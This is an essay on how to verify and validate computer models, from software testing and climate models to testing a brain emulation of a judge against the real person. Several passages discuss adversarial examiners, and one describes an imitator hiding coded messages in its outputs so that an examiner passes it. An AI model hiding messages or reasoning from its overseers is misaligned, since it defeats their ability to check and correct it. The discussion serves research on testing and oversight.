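Even a short program can have too many possible runs to test them all. In *Software Intensive Science* (2014), Symons and Horner count a program's *paths*, the different routes a computer can take through its instructions. An instruction such as "if the mass is below ten units, skip to line 100" creates two paths, a second independent branch makes four, and *n* such branches make 2ⁿ. Symons and Horner estimate that real programs have about one branch every ten lines, so a program of 1,000 lines has about 100 branches and 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion paths a second would take about 4 × 10¹³ years, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe. A global climate model has several million lines (Jebeile and Crucifix, *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, 2020).

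Symons and Horner put the practical limit for complete testing at about 300 lines of code. They argue that for longer programs, nobody can in general know how the errors are distributed. In a later paper, *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019), they add that years of trouble-free use don't solve this problem, because the program will still have followed only a tiny fraction of its possible paths.

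Software testers try only some of the paths through a program. The engineer Jack Ganssle explains a common rule that each added "if" raises the minimum number of tests by one, so 100 branches need at least 101 tests. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a method called structured testing that also requires tests in proportion to a program's complexity. Such tests can run every branch in both directions and still miss a fault that depends on a combination of branches. For example, one branch might convert temperatures to Fahrenheit and another, sixty lines later, might compare them with a limit in Celsius, so the comparison would be wrong only in runs that take both branches.

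Symons and Horner also argue that ordinary statistics cannot in general fill the gap, because branching programs may not meet the conditions for using them. This seems too strong. A tester can draw questions at random from those the program will actually face and count the failures, without knowing anything about the paths through the code. If 3,000 such questions produce no failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. But that figure holds only for questions drawn in the same way, so it does not cover those an AI finds by searching for unusual questions.

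A proof can show that a program is correct for every input. Jebeile and Ardourel give the example of a short program that computes nᵐ. It sets *r* to 1 and a counter *i* to *m*, then repeatedly multiplies *r* by *n* and lowers *i* by one until *i* reaches 0. At the start, r × nⁱ = nᵐ, because *r* is 1 and *i* is *m*. Each pass multiplies *r* by *n* and divides nⁱ by *n*, so the equation stays true. When *i* reaches 0, nⁱ is 1, so *r* must equal nᵐ. The proof holds for all positive whole numbers *n* and *m*.

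*Formal methods* automate this sort of reasoning. A tool called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, which is 132,000 lines long, contains no run-time errors, such as division by zero. Symons and Horner accept that formal methods have had impressive results. Their 2019 proof shows only that no method works for all programs and all requirements, and Ana's engineers need a method only for her program and its requirements.

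Proofs also have gaps. The one above assumes *r* can be any size, but a real computer has limited space to store it. In June 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket exploded 40 seconds into its flight after its software tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it.

All this is fairly good support for the claim that Ana's program computes what her engineers intended. There are an enormous number of possible paths, but her simulator applies the same few rules to every neuron, so a proof about those rules covers all the paths, as the proof about the loop does. Such a proof would not reveal an error in the scan.

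### Confirmed but never validated

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They write mainly about groundwater and rock chemistry but expect the same to be true of many biological models, and their argument applies readily to a simulated brain.

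Their first premise is that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where they have established every component independently. Natural systems are open. For example, a groundwater model requires values for how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but hydrologists have measured this at only a limited number of places. Every prediction therefore depends on many assumptions besides the model itself. If the prediction fails, it may be unclear whether the model or one of those assumptions is wrong. If it succeeds, a different model might have succeeded too, or two mistakes might have cancelled out.

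Treating a model's success as proof is a fallacy. The paper gives the example of an author who promises to stay at home and revise if it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home revising can't conclude that it is raining. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can *confirm* a model only by degrees, and more strongly when they are numerous and varied. They also cite a review of five studies that checked the forecasts of groundwater models some years later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately.

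Engineers can reply that they never claimed their models were true. The standard definition of validation concerns how accurate a model is for its intended uses, and an error of a few degrees may be harmless in a model of a steam pipe. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some writers called validation essential and others called it impossible. Much of this dispute is about the word, since they do not all seem to mean the same thing by it. But Oreskes and colleagues ask who decides what is acceptable when a model only has to be adequate. There are safety regulations for the pipe, but the overseer has none for Ana.

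Their point about cancelling errors also holds under the changed definition. The judge's brain is at least as open a system as an aquifer. Her answers depend on her hormones, how she slept and what she read that morning, and a scan may miss much of what determines the strength of a connection between two cells. Ana could agree with her on a hundred cases because two faults happened to offset each other in all of them.

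The overseer has a great advantage over a hydrologist or a climate scientist because the judge can answer new questions. Each one is another test of the model, and some should have nothing to do with policy. Oreskes and colleagues recommend testing a model even in circumstances far from its intended use, despite the objection that this wastes resources and may lead people to reject a model that is adequate for its task. If Ana laughs at jokes that the judge finds dull, the difference may not matter for questions about water pipes, but it is a sign that something in the model is wrong.

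This advantage may not last. Oreskes and colleagues remark that hydrologists who wanted perfect knowledge of a site would have to mine it out, and so destroy it. If scanning the judge's brain likewise requires cutting it into thin slices, the overseer must collect her answers before the scan and cannot ask her follow-up questions afterward.

### Tuning

Modellers rarely know all the numbers a model needs, so they adjust the unknown ones until the output matches observations, which is called *tuning* or calibration. Hydrologists, for example, know the water pressure at their wells much better than the properties of the rock in between, so they try different values for the rock until the simulated pressures match the measured ones. This is a sensible way to estimate the rock's properties, but the match is weak evidence that the model is sound. Jebeile and Barberousse note that scientists can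 make a model fit the available data even when they know its hypotheses are questionable.

A match with data counts in a model's favour only if a bad model would probably have failed to match. Suppose the overseer thinks a model is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 95 per cent of good models would match the data. If tuning allows 90 per cent of bad models to match too, a match should raise the overseer's confidence that the model is good from 50 per cent to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. If the overseer instead uses data that nobody tuned the model to fit, and only 10 per cent of bad models would match those, a match should raise that confidence to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 per cent.

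Some hydrologists divide their data in two, tune the model on one part and test it on the other. Oreskes and colleagues say that the model typically does badly on the test, and that the modellers then adjust it until it fits the second part too, so all the data ends up being used for tuning. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy".

A learned imitation of the judge would be made almost entirely by tuning, so its agreement with the judge on the training material means very little. An emulation made from a scan might need much less adjustment, and agreement with the judge the first time it was switched on would be strong evidence. But the engineers would probably have to guess many quantities that the scan didn't show, and they would be tempted to adjust them until Ana sounded right.

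In both cases the overseer should keep a set of the judge's answers hidden from the engineers. If Ana does badly on this set and the engineers use it to repair her, it no longer works as an independent test, and the overseer has to get a new set from the judge. Climate scientists don't have this option, because they have only one past to test against.

### When errors in the method and the model cancel

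Tuning also makes the two halves of the engineers' routine harder to separate. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that scientists often can't separate them in practice. To verify a simulation, they need a mathematical argument that its output is close to the true solution of equations chosen beforehand. They seldom have one for a complex, nonlinear model. Instead, they show that their equations and method of calculation *together* give reliable results, mostly by comparing those results with what they already know about the world.

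A simulation's equations are often a compromise between the best description of nature and what a computer can handle. Winsberg's *Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) adds that modellers sometimes choose equations to cancel out errors from the grid. Winsberg concludes that when such a model matches observations, the match supports the equations and the grid together, but neither separately.

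The philosopher Margaret Morrison replied in 2015 that Winsberg exaggerates. She argued that past mistakes with numerical methods don't show the methods are unsound, and that engineers have well-developed techniques for checking them, including manufactured solutions, that need no data about the world. Jebeile and Ardourel agree with Morrison where safety is at stake. Their main example is ADCIRC, a model that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study flooding from hurricanes. The model divides land and sea floor into more than 1.2 million pieces. Baugh and Altuntas used a logic tool to check, among other things, that its mesh of triangles was well formed and that the rule for when a triangle changes from dry to wet was sound.

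This answers less of Winsberg's argument than Jebeile and Ardourel suggest. The tool checked parts of the program, within bounds that its users set, and did not show that the calculated water levels were close to the true solution. Also, in a survey of 283 people who work with models, only 21 per cent reported using formal methods for verification, while 36 per cent reported relying on systematic trial and error. Winsberg has since conceded that the separation more or less works in some engineering contexts, such as simulations of the nuclear stockpile. How well it works elsewhere seems to vary by field.

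Ana's engineers could keep the two jobs apart at first by testing the neuron simulator before loading anyone's scan into it. But suppose the time step is too coarse, which makes the simulated cells fire slightly too often, and the engineers later weaken the connections between cells until Ana's speech sounds normal. The two errors now cancel in ordinary conversation, but they may not when she is angry or grieving and her brain is active in a different way.

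A careful team would choose the time step using tests that don't involve Ana's behaviour, and would repeat verification and validation after its last adjustment. Going back and forth between the two during the work doesn't prevent a clean test at the end. Jebeile and Ardourel make a similar point against Johannes Lenhard, another philosopher of simulation, who argues that scientists can't verify a model before they have set its adjustable numbers.

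### Modules that hide each other's errors

Errors can also cancel between the parts of a model. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that this makes complex climate models extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to understand piece by piece. A climate model has separate modules for parts of the climate such as the atmosphere, the ocean and sea ice, and these modules constantly exchange results. Scientists judge the model mainly by how the whole performs, and they adjust the modules until it performs well, so each module is fitted to the faults of the others. They then can't trace the model's later successes or failures to particular modules. Lenhard and Winsberg therefore expect different climate models to keep producing different forecasts.

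Suppose that clouds cool a region by 2 degrees and ocean currents warm it by 3, for a net warming of 1 degree. A model that has the clouds cooling by only 1.5 degrees will be half a degree too warm. If someone compensates by reducing the ocean's contribution to 2.5, the total will be right even though both modules are wrong. If another team then corrects the clouds, the total will drop to 0.5 degrees, so improving one module will have made the model's total less accurate.

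O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists do find the sources of errors, perhaps because they know from long experience how their models behave. He suggests that they state in advance which errors they expect and compile a "repertoire" of known ones. But several recent models gave figures outside the consensus range for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and according to *Fixing High-ECS Models* it has not been easy to find out why. O'Loughlin's evidence counts against the claim that tracing errors to their sources is "impossible", though doing so may still be "extremely difficult".

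In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, Newman blames careless programming for this problem as well as for opacity. Better programming can't help with the judge's brain, because its regions have spent fifty years adjusting to one another. If the scan gets one region slightly wrong, the others will still be adjusted to the original. The engineers might then change a healthy region to make up for the faulty one, and Ana would have the same problem as the model with the clouds.

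They can guard against this by testing regions one at a time. If they can record the signals entering and leaving a region of the judge's brain while she thinks about a case, they can feed the same input to the simulated region and compare the outputs. The rest of the emulation isn't involved in the test, so it can't mask a fault in that region. The test doesn't require anyone to know what the region contributes to her judgment, so an overseer who uses Ana as a black box can still ask for the results.

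## When an emulation counts as the same judge as the person

The second of the six claims is that Ana answers as the judge would on the questions that someone has tested. Testing this requires a standard for how much their answers may differ, because the judge herself wouldn't use the same words twice and might decide a close case differently on different days. An overseer who allowed no differences would reject every emulation, but allowing too many would mean accepting a different person with the judge's memories.

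### Copying a brain without understanding it

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for copying brains, assumes that nobody needs to understand a brain as a whole in order to copy it. Engineers need a database of its parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes over time. They have to know how a patch of cortex is organised, but not why it is organised that way. For example, if synchronised rhythms help a brain to form concepts, and those rhythms arise from the neurons, an accurate simulation of the neurons will produce them even if the engineers don't know about them.

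This works only if there is a level below which finer detail stops mattering, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*. Lasers have it, so a physicist can predict how a laser's light builds up without tracking single atoms. Turbulent fluids don't have it, and nobody knows whether brains do. In one experiment, stimulating individual neurons influenced decisions about a sensation, so very small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. Most people at the workshop guessed that an emulation would need at least a model of neurons firing, and at most one that also tracked chemical concentrations in each small compartment of a cell.

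The roadmap grades success in levels:

| Level | Name | What the engineers must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the brain's components of a certain size and how they interact |
| 1b | Complete scan | A detailed three-dimensional scan of a brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A map of one brain that combines the scan with the parts list |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A simulation that shows basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or waking |
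| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and ability to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity typical of one particular brain, and closer to it than any other brain's |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, ideally so well that people who know the original can't tell them apart |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
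| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

Sandberg and Bostrom set aside the last three levels as poorly understood and hard to measure. Levels 6b and 6c don't matter for claim 2, since a program could rank policies as the judge would without being conscious or being her. Level 5 is too weak for claim 2, because it requires only that the emulation be more like the judge's brain than any other brain is. Suppose the judge agrees with her most like-minded colleague on 80 per cent of hard cases and with Ana on 85 per cent. Ana is then closer to the judge than anyone else is, but still decides 15 per cent of hard cases differently.

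The roadmap also concedes that engineers need some understanding of high-level phenomena to test a simulation. They might be able to copy the judge without a theory of moral judgment, but to check the copy they need a view on which differences between it and the original matter.

### Which differences matter

An emulation can't be expected to match a brain exactly if tiny differences in the brain grow as they do in the weather. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave in this *chaotic* way, so a brain very plausibly does too. They suggest that, because real brains work despite being noisy, an emulation might be good enough if its errors are smaller than that noise. It would then behave in a way that the original brain could have behaved by chance.

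In *Faithful simulation* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, asks how to explain to an AI the task of scanning a human and running the result. He calls a simulation adequate if the expected value of what follows from using it differs by less than some small amount from the expected value of what follows from using the original. By this measure, it doesn't matter if the simulated Ana chooses different words, it matters a little if she reverses her ranking of two policies of nearly equal merit, and it matters a great deal if she stops caring about strangers.

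An AI can't apply this definition without already knowing what is valuable, which is what it was trying to learn from Ana. Yudkowsky therefore hopes for a stricter criterion that is easier to state. It would rule out any change that turns the simulated person into a psychopath, and probably many harmless changes too, but engineers still wouldn't have to simulate every particle.

Yudkowsky argues that requiring an emulation to preserve whatever the brain computes already involves a value judgment, even though the requirement doesn't mention value. One can equally well describe a brain as computing whether the number of synapse activations is odd or even. No emulation will preserve that, because a single extra activation reverses it, and nobody minds. People do care whether the emulation preserves the judge's sense of fairness, but the AI can't learn from facts about neurons alone that it should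 treat the two differently.

### A small error that every synapse shares

Errors smaller than the noise can still be harmful. Yudkowsky points out that many tiny errors can add up if they all point the same way. His example is a simulation in which every synapse, or connection between neurons, releases slightly too much of the chemical serotonin, when some should have released too much and others too little.

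If a million synapses each have a random error of about 1 per cent, some are too strong and others too weak, so the errors mostly cancel. Their average is off by about 1 per cent divided by √1,000,000, or 0.001 per cent. A bias of 0.1 per cent shared by all the synapses is a tenth of the size of the random error in any one of them, so it is easy to mistake for noise. But averaging doesn't reduce the bias, which ends up 100 times larger than the remaining random error.

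A tester can use the same arithmetic to find the bias. The average of 400 measurements has a random error of 1 per cent divided by √400, or 0.05 per cent. A bias of 0.1 per cent is twice that, a "two-sigma" result, which is about the weakest that most scientists would take seriously. With 2,500 measurements, the bias would be five times the random error and hard to dismiss.

The tester has to know which synapses to average. Suppose that half the synapses are 0.1 per cent too strong and the other half 0.1 per cent too weak, and that the stronger half carries the judge's concern for people she can see. The errors cancel in the average over all million synapses, so measuring more of them wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone who knew about the two halves could take 200 measurements from each and find a difference of 0.2 per cent, which is again twice the random error. But an overseer who uses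 Ana as a black box doesn't know what any synapse is for, so she has no reason to divide them this way. Trying every division wouldn't help, because there are about 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ ways to split a million synapses into two groups, and about one in twenty of these would look biased by chance.

Many shared errors should still be easy to find. If every synapse has the same bias, the cause is probably a rule they all follow, and engineers can check that rule against real synapses one quantity at a time. An error that depends on where a synapse is or what it connects would be much harder to find.

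Whether such a bias would change anyone's morals is a separate question. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or a single 30 mg dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin. The volunteers then chose repeatedly between money for themselves and mildly painful electric shocks, which went either to them or to a stranger. People on the placebo would give up about 44p to spare the stranger one shock and 35p to spare themselves, while people on citalopram would give up about 73p and 60p. Their pain thresholds didn't change, and none of the 16 feelings the researchers asked about changed enough to stand out. In a second experiment, levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, weakened people's usual tendency to spare strangers more than themselves.

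A change in brain chemistry can therefore alter how heavily harm weighs in someone's choices while the person seems much the same. The dose disturbed the brain by far more than 0.1 per cent, though, and a healthy brain's chemistry presumably varies by more than 0.1 per cent in an ordinary day. The drug also made people more reluctant to cause harm, whereas Yudkowsky worries about a psychopath. The result is more worrying for a coarse emulation. The simplest kind of model that most of the Oxford workshop thought sufficient includes only firing neurons and changing connections, so it has no separate number for serotonin. Serotonin's effects would be spread over other numbers, and a tester would not know where to look for them.

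### An examiner who can't tell them apart

Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, proposed a standard that doesn't require the tester to choose an average. A copy is adequate if an examiner who sees only questions and answers finds it hard to tell from the original. The examiner should be about as capable as the system that made the copy, and that system tries its best to fool the examiner. Developers have trained image generators in a similar way, with one network producing pictures and another trying to tell them from real photographs. Chaos is not a great obstacle to meeting this standard, because Ana's answers can differ from the judge's as long as they don't give her away. Christiano expected a powerful examiner to learn to detect any really important difference.

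Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define a standard of this kind exactly, for programs that estimate probabilities. Suppose that a program estimates each patient's chance of surviving for five years. A medical board receives a patient's file with an outcome attached, which is either what really happened or a random draw based on the program's estimate. The program passes if, for every examiner A in a chosen class,

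|P(A answers "real" when the outcome is real) − P(A answers "real" when it is a draw)| ≤ ε.

Dwork and colleagues consider four degrees of access: the board might see only the files, see the program's estimates too, query the program about any patient, or even read its code. They prove, under plausible assumptions, that a program may have to be far more complex than its examiners to pass when they can query it or read its code. They conclude that auditors should at least have the right to query such programs. Ana's overseer can go further than the board, because the judge can also answer questions about invented cases.

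An emulation passes if the examiners it faces cannot tell it from the person, but other examiners might. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which it is already determined which half will have a certain outcome, but no efficient examiner can tell the two halves apart. A program that gives everyone a 50 per cent chance then passes, although it is wrong about every person. Similarly, if the judge settled some hard cases by a principle too subtle for the examiner to notice, Ana could settle them by an arbitrary rule and still pass. Comparing their answers case by case would reveal the disagreement, but the overseer would then need to know how often the judge disagrees with herself.

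In the discussion under Arbital's *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky called the approach promising and listed ways it might fail. One was that an equally clever examiner might always spot the emulation, especially if it took shortcuts to run faster than a brain. Good and bad copies would then both fail the examiner's test. Christiano agreed that this was a big problem for some outputs, but not for a one-bit answer, meaning a choice between two options.

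Ana's choice between the treatment and the pipes is a single bit, so the overseer could show the examiner her rankings and hide her reasons. Her phrasing then couldn't reveal that she is an emulation. But her reasons might contain the only visible sign of a real fault, and by choosing what to hide, the overseer would again be deciding which differences matter.

Christiano added the opposite problem, that an equally clever examiner might fail to recognise a poor copy. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of people who send in photographs of cat drawings. If the imitator hides coded messages in its own photographs, an examiner who can't detect the code will pass the imitator.

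The same page describes another method, in which the imitator gives a probability for each possible answer and is scored on the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. This leaves no room for hidden messages, but it is hard to know what counts as a good score. If Ana's program gave a 70 per cent chance to the ranking that the judge chose, a perfect copy might have given 99 per cent, or the judge might have been that undecided.

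A bias that appears only on rare questions is a more ordinary danger than a secret code. Suppose Ana matches the judge on everything except choices between living people and people not yet born, which make up one question in 10,000. An examiner who draws 1,000 questions at random has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing one of these, and needs about 30,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance. For an examiner who sees one random question, the difference in the inequality above is at most 0.0001. If the overseer sets ε at 0.01, Ana passes even if she gets every question about future people wrong. An examiner who can choose the questions will do much better, but only if they think to ask about future people.

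Developers of language models face a similar problem, because a model can behave well in a small trial and then give out dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, and track how the largest of these probabilities grows as they add queries. Their forecasts hold for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they tested. An overseer could likewise ask Ana each question many times, with small variations, and record how often her answers differ from the judge's. This would warn the overseer of a fault that affects many questions slightly and a few severely, but not of one that affects only a few questions, because the other answers would show no trend to extrapolate.

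### Is a fragile mind harder to copy or easier to check?

Diego Caleiro, another contributor to LessWrong, questions in *Human Minds are Fragile* the assumption, made in constructions like Christiano's, that specifying a human-like mind is easier than teaching a machine human values. A small dose of LSD can make people believe they can fly, and losing a small part of the frontal lobes can profoundly change their moral intuitions. So finding the simplest program that keeps acting like a given person may be at least as hard as teaching values directly.

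Christiano replied that fragility makes a person easier to specify. A slightly wrong simulation makes bad predictions, so anyone who observes the real person can quickly rule it out. A fault that changes 5 per cent of Ana's answers has about a one in 30,000 chance (0.95²⁰⁰) of escaping a test of 200 random questions.

Other readers thought Caleiro had overstated the evidence from brains. He had said that tampering with the amygdala, a small structure involved in emotion, could produce a would-be serial killer. One reader objected that even if many killers have damage there, most people with that damage may not become killers. Another said scientists are still very poor at predicting how a given injury will affect a given patient.

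Evidence from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, gives some support to both sides. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that these patients typically judge moral dilemmas normally, unless the dilemma involves seriously injuring someone with their own hands. In those cases, they are more willing than other people to kill one person to save several, and they decide faster. An examiner might soon notice the difference by asking about killing, but not by asking about tax fraud. The evidence is limited, however, as *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* notes that one of the key findings came from only six patients.

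The same patients tend to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, more strongly than healthy people do. If Ana had a comparable fault, she might give more weight to this year's patients and less to the water pipes, although being impatient about one's own money is not the same as caring less about future people.

Such a fault may also show up outside the answers. In a card game with risky and safe decks, healthy players sweat slightly before they choose, and these patients don't. Christiano had suggested letting the examiner request measurements on the simulated brain, but doubted that it would help much. He may have been too pessimistic about this kind of fault. If the emulation had a simulated body, the card game could reveal that the sweat response was missing before anyone thought to ask about killing.

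Christiano's reply works for faults that show up in ordinary answers or in answers to questions the examiner thinks to ask, as long as the judge is available for comparison. Caleiro's worry remains for faults that show up only in answers to rare questions or when conditions change. He later added that brains are robust to the troubles animals commonly face, such as ageing and internal bleeding, but not necessarily to the changes that become possible once a brain is software. No brain has had to survive a century alone at a computer terminal, either.

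Fragility creates a further problem even if Christiano is right. The examiner can reject a bad copy but can't tell the engineers how to make a good one, and if minds are fragile, the engineers will probably make many bad copies first. This hardly matters in his 2012 construction, because nobody has to run the search, but real engineers would have to switch on one version after another.

### What the test runs might do to the emulation

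Those versions might be able to suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, calls the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as saying that if it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, "the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the simulated tail". By this analogy, a copy of a judge would deserve at least as much care as a human subject in an experiment.

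Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine the development of an emulation called Emma. A fictional company assembles her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and repairs her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she is still in a state like dreaming or psychosis, and she needs about another million years to think coherently. Her makers then trick her into believing that she has escaped, watch what she does, erase her memory and adjust her again. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values survive. Bradley and Saad use this scenario, which they don't offer as a forecast, to identify ten ways in which the makers plausibly wrong her, including creating her for such a purpose, deleting copies of her, deceiving her and causing her pain.

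Several of these wrongs, such as hiding the tests from Ana and restoring her to a saved state after each question, are also good testing methods. The judge could agree to all this before the scan, but she probably could not agree on behalf of a damaged copy, which might no longer want what she wanted.

Bradley and Saad also consider the defence that the makers could compensate Emma with pleasure. They reply that compensating someone later doesn't undo a wrong, and that giving the finished Emma pleasure doesn't help the copies deleted along the way. The makers also can't easily claim self-defence when they delete a dangerous copy, because they created the danger. Bradley and Saad conclude that companies should delay building such systems until these problems are resolved.

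If Ana takes ten minutes over each question, she would experience about 208 days of testing to answer the 30,000 questions needed to find a one-in-10,000 fault. If engineers put a thousand faulty versions through the whole test, the total would be about 570 years of experience. Christiano's argument suggests that most versions would fail early, and engineers could stop those after a few minutes, but stopping a version may amount to killing someone.

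Yudkowsky wants a criterion that an AI can check without running a whole mind. He is especially concerned about an AI that observes millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each, which could amount to creating millions of people and then killing them. He would prefer it to compare simulated neurons, synapses, and at most about two interacting cortical columns (small blocks of tissue in the brain's outer layer) with real ones. If these parts behaved correctly, the AI could be confident that a brain built from them would too. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly suggest that engineers could run a small simulation at the highest possible resolution, then find out how much detail they can remove before its behaviour noticeably changes.

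Yudkowsky admits that such tests may miss errors that build up across the whole brain, such as small differences between neurons that together lead to an 80 per cent chance of schizophrenia. Engineers could still test small pieces of tissue before running whole minds. If the early tests rejected 990 of the thousand faulty versions, the 570 years would fall to less than six, but the remaining ten would have faults that appear only in a whole mind.

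## How closely existing simulations match the brains and people they model

Nobody can yet give an emulated judge such tests, because nobody has scanned a human brain and run the result. The nearest evidence comes from two kinds of work. Neuroscientists have built models of animal brains from *connectomes*, which are maps of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. These models copy a brain's mechanism, but animals such as flies can't rank policies. Other researchers have made language models answer as particular people. The language models can rank policies, but they learned from the people's words and don't copy anyone's brain.

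Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model an emulation only if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original brain. By their definition, a language model trained on someone's diary is only a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

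### Flies run from their wiring diagrams

Models of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reproduce some of its basic behaviour in a simulated body. No recording has captured more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, so nobody can compare a model with the animal neuron by neuron. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports models of single regions of the mouse brain, such as one of 50,000 neurons from the visual cortex. The whole mouse brain has about 70 million.

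In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated about five minutes of activity in all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, at 1/120 of normal speed. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. Their work shows that computers can simulate that many neurons, but the model doesn't capture how any particular person thinks.

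The best tests so far use the fruit fly, because several complete fly connectomes exist. Schons describes a 2024 model in which researchers at Berkeley sent sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The model's activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, although the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to stop it from interfering.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly. They kept every setting at the value an earlier model had used, so that they could not tune the network to succeed. They chose 15 pathways whose functions biologists already know, and they wrote down in advance what would count as a pass. As a control, they used a rewired network in which each neuron had the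 same number of connections but different partners. Seven pathways passed. For example, sugar signals activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter signals suppressed it.

They then gave the network a simulated body and placed it in arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls. The fly reached 95 per cent of the sources, and the rewired fly reached 18 per cent. When they replayed the first fly's leg commands with its senses disconnected, the body reached 2 per cent.

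This is less impressive than it sounds, because two hand-written rules connect the network to the body. One rule decides which way to turn by comparing the odour on the left and right. The connectome supplies that rule with a single number for how attractive the odour is. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the connectome computes the turn. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system in *The cyborg fly* (2026) and concluded that the hand-written rule produced the navigation.

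Muñoz Arias also ran one female and one male connectome to see what the wiring does by itself. Both simulated flies extended their mouthparts to sugar and resisted a push on a leg joint, and the male's network signalled take-off when a dark disc loomed towards it. Neither could stand up, walk on six legs or fly stably without an engineered controller. Other researchers have made a simulated fly body walk normally by connecting it to a worm's connectome through a trained decoder.

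Ana's engineers could make the same mistake. They would need a program to turn the activity of her simulated speech areas into sentences. If they used a language model trained on the judge's writings, Ana might sound like a thoughtful judge whatever her simulated brain was doing. Minnick's rewired network suggests that they could check for this by scrambling the connections in a copy of Ana and seeing whether the sentences still make sense.

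### What the wiring leaves out

Many of the failures in the fly simulation have known causes. In a real fly, for example, the neuron that triggers an emergency take-off drives the jumping muscle partly through an electrical connection, which the connectome doesn't record. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand, the pathway worked.

The model has a worse problem with the steering neurons, which turned the simulated fly in the opposite direction from a real one, even though the map of the connections was largely right. In a real fly, these neurons turn the animal by lowering the activity of the legs on one side. The model has no background activity, so there was nothing to lower.

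Minnick and colleagues trained 20 simulated flies by pairing an odour with a punishment signal. All of them walked to the odour before training, and none did afterwards. But flies that received the punishment without the odour later avoided the odour just as much, a fault that would have been missed without this comparison. About two thirds of the model's neurons that should respond to particular odours were active all the time, so any punishment weakened the response to every odour. When the researchers reduced the strength of one class of connections to 15 per cent, only the flies that had received the odour and punishment together learned to avoid the odour.

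A tester who tried only the paired training would have passed the faulty version. An overseer should also check that Ana's answers change when the reasons for them disappear. If she puts the treatment first after reading about the patients' suffering, she should be less inclined to do so when the report describes a mild illness.

All these comparisons are with flies in general, so they don't show that a model behaves like the individual fly whose brain the researchers scanned, which Sandberg and Bostrom's fifth level requires. Zanichelli and colleagues say that data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal are exceptionally rare. Muñoz Arias found differences between the female and male models, but some came from gaps in the data. The female model responded to moving patterns by steering only to the right, because nobody had labelled most of the cell types in her left eye. Two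 emulated judges might similarly disagree because of the quality of their scans.

### Proposed tests and dates

Zanichelli and colleagues criticise the field for having no standard test for an emulation. They want testers to check the model's predictions of neural activity, but also to put it in a body and compare its behaviour with the animal's, and to interfere with both in the same way, for example by silencing the same neurons. They suggest grading a model's outputs by how complex the behaviour is, whether it holds up in unfamiliar situations, how much of a personality it shows, and whether it learns over seconds, days or years. They also scored existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten.

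Researchers can test a simulated copy of a judge by using mild interventions on the judge, though nobody will silence her neurons for this purpose. If citalopram makes the judge more reluctant to harm strangers, as it did Crockett's volunteers, the corresponding change to the simulated chemistry of Ana, her copy, should make Ana more reluctant too. There would be no particular reason to expect a model that had only learned to repeat the judge's usual answers to pass this test.

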